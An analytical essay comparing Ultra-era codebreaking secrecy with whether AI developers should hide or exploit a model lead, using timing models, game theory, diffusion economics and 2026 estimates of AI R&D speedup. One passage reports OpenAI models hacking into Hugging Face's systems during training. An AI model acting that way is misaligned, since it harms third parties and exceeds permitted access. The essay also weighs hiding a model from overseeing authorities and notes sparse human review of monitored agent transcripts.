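The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. Another way to find it is to compare the two choices directly. Using the advantage at stake *s* is worth *s* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the holder should act when

*s* ≥ *wV*(*P* − *S*).

The difference *P* − *S* is how much using the advantage adds to the risk of losing it. If use adds no risk, there is never a reason to wait.

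In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a fair die sets the stakes and *w* is 0.9. The examples below use the same die but no discounting (*w* = 1). The values of *P* and *S* in them are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for Ultra or for an AI model.

The first case is a cipher break that its owners use carelessly. Left alone, it would probably last (*P* = 0.95), but the enemy is likely to notice any use (*S* = 0.3). With a threshold of 5, *p* is 1/3 and *G* is 5.5, so *V* = 1.83 / (1 − 0.10 − 0.63), or about 6.9. Thresholds of 4 and 6 give 6.7 and 6.3, so 5 is the best of the three. The direct rule gives the same result, because 6.9 × 0.65 is about 4.5, so only a 5 or a 6 is worth the risk.

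If the same codebreakers have good cover stories, so that *S* rises to 0.9, the value jumps to about 36, and they should act on anything worth 2 or more. The Allies banned actions that the enemy could trace to Ultra alone. This made Ultra more usable, because cover from the scouting planes let commanders act on decrypts often instead of saving them for a few important occasions.

An ordinary AI lead might have *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.78. Rivals will probably match it before long whether or not the owner uses it, and using it reveals little that would speed them up. The value is about 16. Under the rule, the owner should act whenever the stake is at least 0.3, which means always. A developer who saved such a lead for a great occasion would mostly just let it expire.

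Real stakes vary more than the rolls of a die. Axelrod and Iliev note that in world politics the most important events matter far more than typical ones, so they also consider stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the results of the three examples for both kinds of stakes.

| Advantage | *P* | *S* | Stakes 1 to 6: act from | Value | Stakes 1 to 32: act from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
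| Cipher break, careless use | 0.95 | 0.30 | 5 | 6.9 | 32 | 33.7 |
| Cipher break with cover stories | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 | 36.4 | 8 | 124.4 |
| AI lead that rivals soon match | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1 | 15.9 | 1 | 47.7 |

With the doubled stakes, the careless codebreakers should wait for the event with the highest stakes, and the careful ones should let small opportunities pass. The AI developer should still act every time. This last result depends less on how the stakes are distributed than the others do, because using the AI lead has so little effect on whether it is lost.

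The model has been easier to illustrate than to test. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low, and its designers took care to hide it, so its stealth was fairly high. The attackers used it at once, as the model recommends. But Axelrod and Iliev estimated these quantities after the event, and when China's actions in a dispute with Japan did not fit the model, they concluded that China had made a mistake. Cases treated this way cannot refute the model. It is still useful for separating persistence, the chance that an advantage will last if unused, which favors waiting, from stealth, the chance that it will survive use, which favors using it now.

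The model also leaves out the enemy's reasoning, which enters only through the number *S*. A model from game theory puts it back.

### A game in which using the secret gives it away

In the 1960s the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated games in which one player knows something that the other does not. In one simple example, two players meet round after round. The informed player chooses the top or bottom row of a table, the rival chooses the left or right column, and the rival pays the number in that cell. A coin toss before the first round decides which of two tables is in force for the whole game:

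- Table A: [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which pays only for top and left.
- Table B: [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which pays only for bottom and right.

Only the informed player knows which table is in use. After each round, both players see the choices, but the rival does not see the payments.

The informed player's obvious strategy is to play top in table A and bottom in table B. This earns 1/2 on average in the first round, when the rival can only guess. But the choice shows the rival which table it is. He then plays right in every later round if it is A and left if it is B, so the informed player earns nothing more.

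Suppose instead that the informed player ignores what he knows and picks a row by tossing a coin each time. Whatever the rival does, this earns 1/4 a round, and the rival learns nothing. The two methods are level after two rounds. After ten, ignoring the information has earned 2.5 and using it has earned 0.5. (The player can do slightly better by ignoring it until the last round and using it then, when the rival has no time left to respond.)

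Over a long game, using the secret only partly does not help either. If the rival thinks the chance of table A is *q*, the informed player can earn *q*(1 − *q*) a round by ignoring what he knows from then on. That is 1/4 at even odds. If he first leaks enough to leave the rival either 80% sure of table A or 80% sure of table B, he earns only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 a round. Aumann and Maschler proved that 1/4 is the best long-run average available here, so his best long-run plan is to behave as if he did not have his valuable secret.

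Bletchley's work was useful despite this result because the Germans were in a different position from the rival in the game. That rival knows from the start that his opponent is informed and only has to work out which of two things the opponent knows. The Germans did not believe that the Allies were informed, so they were not looking for the meaning behind each move.

Cover stories were the other way to use a secret without giving it away. In the game, only knowledge of the table can explain the informed player's choice of row, but a sinking in the Mediterranean could also be explained by the scout aircraft that had just flown over. Suppose a German officer thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the British are reading his ciphers. If a sinking without a scout is ten times likelier when the ciphers are broken than when they are safe, two such sinkings bring him to about even odds. If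 a scout always appears first, and a sinking is then only 1.1 times likelier, it takes 49 sinkings to bring him to the same point. The figures are invented, but the example shows how cover could eventually fail. Cover slows the enemy's learning without stopping it, and the Allies needed it to last only until 1945.

The result also depends on the rival having a good reply once he learns the truth. If the tables are instead [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, 1]], the rival's choice of column makes no difference. The informed player earns 1 in every round by using what he knows and only 1/2 by ignoring it. The rival learns which table is in play after one round, but he can't lower the informed player's payoff.

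Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose that the rival's best reply cuts the informed player's gain from 1 to some amount *x*, with tables [[1, *x*], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [*x*, 1]]. In the long run, open use earns *x* a round, while ignoring the information earns (1 + *x*)/4, so open use is better whenever *x* is more than 1/3. In this game, ignoring the information to keep it secret is better only if the rival's reply would destroy more than two-thirds of its value. The exact fraction depends on the tables, but the right question about an AI advantage is still how much of it would be left after the rival's best reply.

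### Which AI advantages depend on secrecy

A developer with a better model has several advantages at once, and they do not all fare alike.

| Advantage | What a rival can do on learning of it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who write software and do research faster with the model | Buy, steal or train a comparable model | Nearly all, until the rival catches up |
| A better way of training models | Copy the method, if its details get out | The model itself, but a shrinking gap |
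| Skill at finding software flaws | Search and harden its own systems | Much of it |
| One particular unknown flaw | Repair it | Little, after the repair spreads |
| An influence campaign that people do not recognise | Expose it and warn the audience | Perhaps little |
| Accurate predictions of one opponent's next move | Become less predictable | Perhaps little |

The first two rows cover most of what people mean by a lead in AI. If a model lets a company's engineers do a week's work in a day, a competitor who finds out can't end that advantage the way Germany could have ended Ultra, by changing its ciphers. The work gets done whether or not the competitor knows how the engineers did it. The same is true of a drug or chip that a hidden model helped to design, and of research that leads to the next model. In the game, the column therefore makes little difference. The competitor can respond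 only by becoming as good, and how quickly it can do that is a separate question from whether it knows.

A secret training method is a little more like Ultra, because its details are worth stealing. But the owner's model works as well after a theft as before, so the owner loses only some of its lead over the thief.

Software flaws are the clearest clandestine capabilities in the table. Long uses them as his example, since a repair may take only a few lines of code and a security update. But repairing one flaw would not stop a model that searches software in general from finding others. Axelrod and Iliev cite a count of over 400 serious problems in one web browser and more than 800 in another over three years, and they say that new versions constantly add more. Bletchley was more exposed because its daily keys all came from one system, so a fourth wheel could shut the codebreakers out of the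 U-boats' traffic altogether.

A government that learned its rival had an exceptional flaw-finding model could respond by isolating more of its own systems and using its own models to search them for flaws. Isolation helped Saudi Aramco in 2012, when Iranian malware spread to 30,000 of the oil company's office computers but not to its critical infrastructure, which was on isolated networks. Neither isolating systems nor repairing flaws is quick or complete. Axelrod and Iliev report that about 30% of published flaws were still unrepaired a month after publication.

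More searching also shortens the time a hoarded flaw stays useful. In the browser data, independent researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the flaws over three years, so an unused flaw was close to permanent. Those figures date from before AI systems could search code on their own. If several developers now have models that can find the same flaws, secrecy protects a stockpile much less and persistence falls. In the timing model, lower persistence is a reason to use a flaw sooner.

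If a developer's model secretly broke a cipher that governments rely on, the developer would be in almost exactly the position the Allies were in with Ultra. It could read the governments' messages only until they changed the cipher, so it would need cover stories, a short list of recipients and the other precautions used at Bletchley. Looking for such weaknesses is a normal use of current models, as Anthropic's published search for weaknesses in cryptography shows. Publishing a weakness lets people repair it, which is a good reason for a company to publish and for an intelligence agency to refuse.

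Whether a lead in persuasion would survive discovery is harder to judge. A campaign that works because readers take its accounts for ordinary people would lose much of its effect once exposed, and an opponent could look for similar accounts elsewhere. If it works because its arguments are good and reach people at the right moment, telling readers that a machine wrote them may change less. Even the designers may not know how much a warning would weaken a given method until someone gives one.

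Predicting an opponent has the structure of the Aumann-Maschler game. If a model can predict from a negotiator's past behaviour when he is bluffing, he can defeat it by changing his habits, provided he suspects it is being used. The old advice to hide the source therefore applies in full, and anyone who used the predictions would want another explanation for their good guesses.

A company can have an advantage that lasts after a rival learns of it and use it to produce others that do not. Rules copied from Ultra make sense for those others, such as a stolen message, an unknown flaw or a covert campaign. Applying them to the model that produced these advantages requires a different argument.

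### What discovery can provoke

One objection is that this test is too narrow. A rival who cannot cancel an AI lead might still take it away by stealing the model, sabotaging the data centre, persuading a government to intervene, or starting to work harder. On this view, secrecy protects an AI developer much as it protected Bletchley, though by a different mechanism.

Axelrod and Iliev describe a case that seems to support this. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China, which supplied 97% of the world's exports of rare earths (metals needed for electronics and cars), stopped selling them to Japan. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. China's share of the market had never been secret, but its customers had been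 complacent about it until China stopped the sales. Axelrod and Iliev thought China should have waited until more was at stake than one fishing captain.

The lesson from rare earths is weaker than it looked in 2014. According to a 2014 assessment, China could no longer coerce other countries by restricting rare-earth exports, yet in 2025 it restricted them again and foreign carmakers soon ran short. Importers had known about the danger for fifteen years but had not removed it, because replacing mines and refineries is slow and expensive. Matching a leading AI model is also slow and expensive, so a rival that learns of one still needs a long time to catch up.

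The four responses differ a good deal in how much harm they could do and how much secrecy would help against them.

Stealing a model can close the gap, but the owner still has the model. A rival that learns of a hidden lead knows there is something worth stealing, and perhaps where it is. Being discovered adds little risk for the best-known developers, because anyone who follows the industry now assumes they have better models than the ones they sell. Discovery would do more harm to a project that nobody had heard of.

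A rival that learns of an AI lead can speed up only if it was holding something back. Firms that already use all the money and computing they can get cannot go faster. A government that had treated AI as a minor matter might react much more strongly, and this is probably the most serious drawback of letting a rival state learn of a large lead.

Sabotage is the closest equivalent to the Germans changing their ciphers, because it can destroy a lead without the rival having to match it. But sabotage is an attack on another country's property and risks retaliation, whereas changing a cipher would only have taken the Germans work. A rival would need to be very frightened to choose sabotage over catching up.

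Regulation could also end an AI lead much as a change of cipher could have ended Ultra. A government can order a company to stop using a model even if nobody has built a better one. Kokotajlo expects secretive companies to fear this kind of shutdown. The developer's own government has this power, but a foreign rival does not. Keeping a model secret to avoid such an order would mean hiding it from the authorities who are supposed to oversee it. Bletchley faced no comparable threat from the British government, which employed it and was the main user of its intelligence.

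The timing model can show how much the objection would matter if it were right. Suppose that open use of an AI lead provokes so strong a response that its stealth falls from 0.78 to 0.5, with persistence still at 0.8. If a die roll sets the stakes, the lead's value drops from about 16 to 7.5, and the owner should wait for a stake of 3 or more before using it. That loss would justify some discretion about what the AI model does and for whom, but it would not justify waiting for a 5, as the careless codebreakers had to.

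This assumes that the lead can be kept secret. If former employees, journalists or the size of the electricity bill will reveal it anyway, rivals will respond the same way whether or not it is used, so waiting to use it does not make it last longer. The Allies could wait because the Germans were not going to read about Bletchley in the newspaper, but staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have already talked to Axios about models their companies have not released.

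## Can a general-purpose capability be exploited by a small circle?

A few officers at each Allied headquarters could get nearly all the value out of Ultra. A decrypt was useful because it changed a decision, usually one made by a single general, and the troops he moved didn't need to know why they were moving. Showing the decrypt to a hundred more people would have raised the risk of a leak and added hardly any benefit, so the Allies lost very little by keeping the list of recipients short.

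An AI model differs from Ultra because it is useful mainly for the work it can do. It can draft a contract, repair software or help design a pump, and most contracts, software and pumps belong to people outside the company that trained it. If only a few people may use the model, most of that work doesn't get done.

### Why some technologies need many users

The economics paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in a journal in 1995) describes a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes its users' own inventing more productive. A computer chip does little by itself, and the gains come when somebody redesigns a hearing aid or a machine tool around it.

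Each side's investment therefore makes the other's more worthwhile. In a much simplified version of their model, a developer chooses the quality *z* of its technology, at a cost of *z*³/3. Each of ten industries then chooses how much to invest, *T*, in adapting to it, at a cost of *T*²/2. An industry gains *zT* and pays half of that to the developer. It does best by investing *T* = *z*/2, so the developer earns *z*²/4 from each industry and chooses *z* = 5. If the developer and the industries planned together, they would choose *z* = 10 and *T* = 10. With only one industry as a customer, the developer would choose *z* = 0.5. The costs are invented, but a developer that depends on sales has more reason to improve its technology when it has more users. A developer with few users needs somebody to pay for the work on other grounds, as the British government paid for Bletchley.

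Adapting also takes time. Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, modelled growth as a series of cycles, each starting with a new general-purpose technology. Output grows slowly or falls while firms build what they need to use the technology, and faster growth comes only afterwards. Electricity fits this pattern. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and many owners who switched put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work.

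### Ding on the rise of great powers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied this theory to international politics in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that, over decades, spreading a general-purpose technology quickly through its whole economy does more to help a country overtake its rivals than the usual explanation, which is inventing first in the most important new industries and keeping the profits for as long as possible.

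One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century, when Britain lost its economic lead. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, though Germany should have done best if invention in new industries decided such contests. On the eve of the First World War, German firms made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities led in chemistry. Ding attributes the American success to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from American gun factories to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By 1907 American workers had more than twice as much machine power each as British or German ones. The United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, though it didn't have the best scientists of the time. It had six engineering schools in 1862 and 126 in 1917.

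The timing supports Ding, since the productivity gains came decades after the inventions, when the machines were in general use. But he has only three historical cases, and America also had a huge home market and plenty of raw materials, whose effects are hard to separate from those of its engineering schools. His argument also concerns decades of economic growth, while a hidden lead might last only a year.

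If Ding is right, every step taken to hide a lead in a general-purpose technology such as AI also keeps out people who could have gained from using it. Bletchley did not have this problem with Ultra, because keeping the circle of readers small protected the source, so it could be used for longer.

The conflict is milder for AI than it would be for a country that tried to hide electricity, because the public already has strong models and only the best ones are hidden. A hospital can reorganise its work around a public model and switch to a better one when it becomes available. If a model is held back for six months, the economy loses the advantage it would have had over the public model during that time, plus whatever firms would have learned from using it.

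### The case for keeping it in-house

Someone who favours secrecy could accept all this and reply that the most valuable uses of AI need no diffusion at all. The argument has four premises:

1. Some kinds of work give the developer an advantage even if nobody outside uses its model. The main candidates are AI research, cyber operations and scientific research.
2. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can do this work in large numbers under a few people.
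3. Nothing else the work needs is scarce enough to hold it up.
4. The developer gives up little by not selling the model.

If all four are true, a small circle can exploit an AI lead almost as fully as the Allies exploited Ultra.

AI research is the clearest of the candidates in the first premise, because a developer can use a better training method directly in its own next model. Cyber operations fit too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI regarded this as a failure, but a developer that wanted such a break-in would not have needed any customers. A break-in yields mostly information, which a few officials could use much as generals used decrypts.

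Science is a more mixed case. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts show that a model can produce research at scale inside one company. But a secret theorem is worth little to its owner unless it has a use, such as breaking a cipher. A secret drug formula helps no one until the drug is tested, manufactured and prescribed. The company can keep the model hidden while it sells the drug, so a small circle can still exploit the capability, but the drug itself has to spread beyond that circle.

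Anthropic has published the best evidence on agents. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is more than four times Bletchley's staff at the start of 1944, though an agent is not equivalent to a person. Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). For 26% of the work, Claude had reached level 4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90%, it had reached at least level 3, where it does large pieces under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

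A very small group can oversee a workforce of this size, but it sees little of the work. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those go to a human. All of these figures come from the company, and it is hard to see how outsiders could produce their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of a model cannot show how much it speeds up the company's own work.

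The third premise is weaker. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic thinks it is heading for, in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more, but adds that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* makes the same point. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a share *f* of a job becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

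1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. If writing code took 80% of the time and agents made it instant, the job would go five times faster, and adding agents could not improve on that.

This limit matters more for military science. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the technology would be decades ahead of what navies had planned for, and nuclear missile submarines might no longer be able to hide. This is an illustration, and its assumption is demanding. For a tenfold speedup, the steps AI cannot hurry, such as building sensors and testing them at sea, could take no more than a tenth of the time the whole process takes now, even if AI made everything else instant. A small circle can design a sensor network in secret, but it needs ships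 and shipyards to deploy it.

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Nobody could test such an attack for real, and the defender could respond with decoys or unpredictable movements. If he is right, even a large secret lead in military science would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

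### What a developer gives up by not selling

Internal use alone doesn't cover a developer's costs. In late 2025 big technology companies planned to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. They would need AI revenues of around $650 billion a year to justify that spending, according to a JPMorgan Chase estimate in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. A company could sell an older model and keep the best one, as developers do now, but only while customers find the older one good enough. A government could pay instead, but the project would cost much more than Bletchley did.

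The loss from slower diffusion depends on how quickly firms would have used the model. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American firms using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the October figures and found 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. The September 2025 figures, which ran from about 7% to 13% depending on firm size, can't be compared directly with the newer ones, because the Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

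Other counts are much higher. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) takes its 86% figure from a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses. The Census Bureau has the most representative sample, so its figures are the most reliable for the whole economy.

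The surveys agree more closely that most firms do little with AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on Census data, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on jobs or productivity over three years. Even in the Goldman Sachs group, only 15% of firms had fully built AI into their main operations.

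This looks like the slow early phase that Helpman and Trajtenberg describe, though it would look the same if AI were not much use to most firms. Either way, a developer that holds back a model for a few months loses little in that time, because few firms would have rebuilt anything around it so soon. The larger loss comes later, if firms start adapting several years after those in a country that shared its best models.

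Software is the main exception. GitHub, which stores much of the world's code, received about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026, The Next Web reports, it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. An AI developer that keeps its best model to itself immediately gives up a lot of use in software, and also withholds a tool that its competitors' engineers would quickly adopt.

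The argument for keeping a model in-house is strongest for AI research and cyber operations, where the developer already has most of what the agents need and selling access would help rivals. This doesn't establish that doing such research in-house makes the lead grow. In most of the economy, the developer is poorly placed to capture the gains alone because it doesn't own the hospitals, shipyards or factories.

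### Restricted access

A developer can also give a model to a limited group, such as named companies, government agencies or people who defend computer systems. Delaney and Acharya, in AI Frontiers, recommend giving it to defenders and treating the months before a public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get anything similar.

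A developer can restrict access to its model and still keep most of its revenue. The payments company Ramp tracks spending by more than 85,000 American businesses. Its chief economist estimates that about 1% of them, or roughly 850 firms, account for 80% of what the whole sample pays OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the magazine Inc. Russia. Among the 1% that spend most on AI, the median firm pays $10,200 a month per employee, compared with $16.32 for the whole sample. Ramp's customers use digital tools more than most businesses, so the figures may exaggerate the concentration. Still, a developer could offer its best model to several hundred firms, refuse everyone else and lose little money. It would also keep the power to withdraw access, and competitors outside the group could not train their own models on its answers.

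Nobody could keep the model's existence secret among several hundred firms, because they have too many employees to hold to the rules that bound Ultra's recipients. Giving defenders the model first also uses up part of the lead, because the developer's own government can no longer exploit the flaws they repair.

The developer also learns less from a small circle of users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounted for nearly half of what agents did through Anthropic's public interface, while other industries had barely started using them. The heaviest spenders in Ramp's data are mostly technology companies, financial firms and start-ups. A developer that served only them would be very slow to learn what a hospital or a shipyard needs.

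Government users have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Giving a few cleared officers a very capable model would help with the kinds of decisions Ultra informed, but it would not change supply, maintenance or training.

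A closer parallel to Ultra is to share what the model produces but withhold the model. Officers who weren't cleared for Ultra received reworded orders, and a company can likewise sell a drug or release a software fix without giving customers access to the model. This works for products that buyers can use without knowing how they were made, but not for office work, where the customer needs the model throughout the day.

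### One enemy or everybody

Ultra provided information about the enemy in one war. The French army didn't know about it in 1944 and 1945, and the worst effect was some baffling estimates. A general AI capability isn't limited to use against an enemy. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's networks can also find them in an ally's, and one that predicts prices can trade against the holder's own citizens or search their messages for dissent. People interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried about governments using AI for surveillance and manipulation, and about a few people gaining control of decisions.

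An outsider who learns of a hidden model also can't easily tell what it is for. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare AI with nuclear technology, which has visible plants and narrow uses. AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so checking them would mean looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. An ally that discovers the model might believe a promise not to use it against them, but couldn't verify that promise. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true.

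The holder therefore has to consider several audiences that want different things. An ally may ask for access in return for its cooperation, and a legislature may ask for an inspection. A publicly traded company wants investors to think highly of its model but would like competitors to underrate it.

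## Does a hidden AI lead grow or shrink with time?

The German networks changed their keys at midnight each day, and Bletchley Park lost its advantage until it found the new ones. But the codebreakers could build on earlier work. Old decrypts showed how a station opened its reports and how its officers signed off, which helped them guess the wording of the next day's messages. Sometimes the Germans sent one message on two networks, and if Bletchley had read it in the easier cipher, it knew what to look for in the harder one. Bletchley also kept its Bombes, card indexes and trained staff from one year to the next.

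Progress in codebreaking therefore did accumulate, but the Germans could wipe out part of it with a routine order, without suspecting anything, as they did to Bletchley's work on the U-boats in early 1942.

### The U-boat blackout

Bletchley's best cribs for U-boat traffic came from weather reports. A U-boat shortened its report with a code book and then enciphered it on Enigma. German shore stations broadcast the same weather in a simpler cipher that Bletchley could read. With a copy of the code book, the codebreakers could work back from the broadcast to what the U-boat's operator had typed.

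On 20 January 1942 the Germans replaced the code book, and on 1 February the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth wheel to their Enigmas. The new wheel had 26 positions, so a Bombe built for three wheels had 26 times as much to search, and Bletchley now had hardly any cribs to search with. Over the next ten months Bletchley solved only three days' keys. One was for 14 March, when the Germans announced the promotion of Karl Dönitz, the U-boats' commander, and also sent the news in another cipher. Even with that crib, six Bombes needed 17 days to find the key.

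Captured code books ended the blackout. On 30 October 1942 British destroyers forced the submarine U-559 to surface in the eastern Mediterranean. Three men from HMS *Petard* got its code books out before it sank, and two of them, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned. With the new weather code book, the codebreakers found that U-boats left the fourth wheel in a neutral position when they sent weather reports, which made the machine behave like the old one. Ordinary Bombes could find the first three wheels, and the fourth then took at most 26 tries. Bletchley was reading U-boat messages again on 13 December.

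Stephen Roskill, the Royal Navy's official historian, gives monthly figures for the shipping that U-boats sank. They sank 327,000 tons in January 1942, an average of about 540,000 tons a month from February to December, and 729,000 tons in November, their best month of the war. It is tempting to put the difference down to the blackout, but several other things changed that year:

- U-boats had reached the American coast in mid-January, before the fourth wheel came in. Ships there sailed alone, often against the lights of coastal towns, and the US Navy did not start coastal convoys until May. Decrypts helped mainly by steering convoys, so they would have done little for these ships.
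- The number of operational U-boats rose from 91 at the start of the year to 212 at the end. That is a factor of 2.3, and November's sinkings were 2.2 times January's.
- German naval codebreakers were reading the cipher that the Allies used to control Atlantic convoys.

The blackout probably did the most harm from August, when the U-boats went back to hunting convoys in mid-ocean. But in March 1943, when Bletchley could read the cipher for most of the month, U-boats still sank 627,000 tons.

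By the same month, Bletchley had also accumulated enough to recover quickly from a setback. On 10 March the Germans replaced the weather book again, and Bletchley expected another long blackout. It was reading the traffic again in about nine days, using the short signals that U-boats sent when they sighted a convoy. It had the code book for those signals from U-559.

Rivals cannot reset an AI developer's lead in this way, so it shrinks only as they improve. Some people think it would grow instead.

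### The claim that AI leads compound

In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the boldest version of the claim concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call it a way to speed up all later military innovation, and they compare a nation that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it got that far.)

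A hidden lead could grow because a developer with a better model than its rivals can use it for AI research before anyone else has one as good. Its research would speed up, so its next model would arrive sooner and do even more of the research. Rodriguez describes this loop, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

But rivals also have models that speed up their research, and if everyone goes twice as fast, nobody pulls ahead. A lead compounds only if being ahead gives the leader a larger speedup than the follower gets, and the difference outweighs whatever helps the follower catch up.

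### A simple model of a lead

The following model is only an illustration. Let *L* be the lead in months, meaning how long the follower would need at its present pace to get where the leader is now. Let *m* be the leader's research speed divided by the follower's. Let *k* be the catch-up rate, the share of the lead that the follower closes each month by copying, reading published work, hiring or stealing. Then

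d*L*/d*t* = (*m* − 1) − *kL*.

Suppose the leader works 30% faster (*m* = 1.3) and the follower closes a tenth of the gap each month (*k* = 0.1). The lead stops changing when 0.3 = 0.1*L*, at 3 months. A lead that starts at 10 months shrinks towards 3, and one that starts at zero grows towards 3. Either way, it covers half the distance in about 7 months. The lead settles at a fixed size even though the leader is always faster, because a bigger lead gives the follower more to copy.

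Compounding changes this by making the speed advantage depend on the lead. Write *m* − 1 = *bL*, so that each month of lead adds *b* to the leader's relative speed. The equation becomes

d*L*/d*t* = (*b* − *k*)*L*,

and the lead grows only if *b* is larger than *k*. With *b* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.15, it halves in about 7 months. With *b* = 0.2 and the same *k*, it doubles in about 14 months.

If the leader also has a constant speed advantage *c* from other sources, such as more money, the lead settles at *c*/(*k* − *b*) as long as *b* is below *k*. With *c* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1, a modest feedback of *b* = 0.03 raises the settled lead from 3 months to 4.3. A feedback loop can therefore help the leader without making the lead grow indefinitely.

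### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic has published far more on this than any other developer, and nearly all of it is self-reported. It says its engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware reports a more direct measure, a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, which would allow more research on the same chips. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast by April 2026, but nobody outside the company has audited the figures.

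The gains that staff report in surveys have risen even faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's researchers put the median gain from their model at 2 times in February, and that the average for Mythos was 4 times. By October the figure was about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

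There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed open-source programmers working with and without AI. In early 2025 they took 19% longer with it, though they thought it had made them faster. In a later trial, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error included no gain. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the programmers who benefit most were avoiding the experiment or leaving out the tasks AI would speed up most.

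A company's research also speeds up less than its workers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain in labour as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings. The paper considers a gain that large very unlikely. Even then, research would not go four times faster, because experiments also need chips. If progress depended equally on labour and computing, for example, quadrupling labour productivity with computing fixed would only double the speed of progress (√4 = 2). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the labour gain from Mythos nearer 1.6, which under the same assumption would make progress only about 1.26 times as fast (√1.6).

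Anthropic's R&D Automation Index avoids some of this. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. That steep rise does not show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but had not yet doubled the pace of progress, a threshold in its safety policy. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just under 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

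METR's staff then worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw scores for unreleased models and figures for training compute, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

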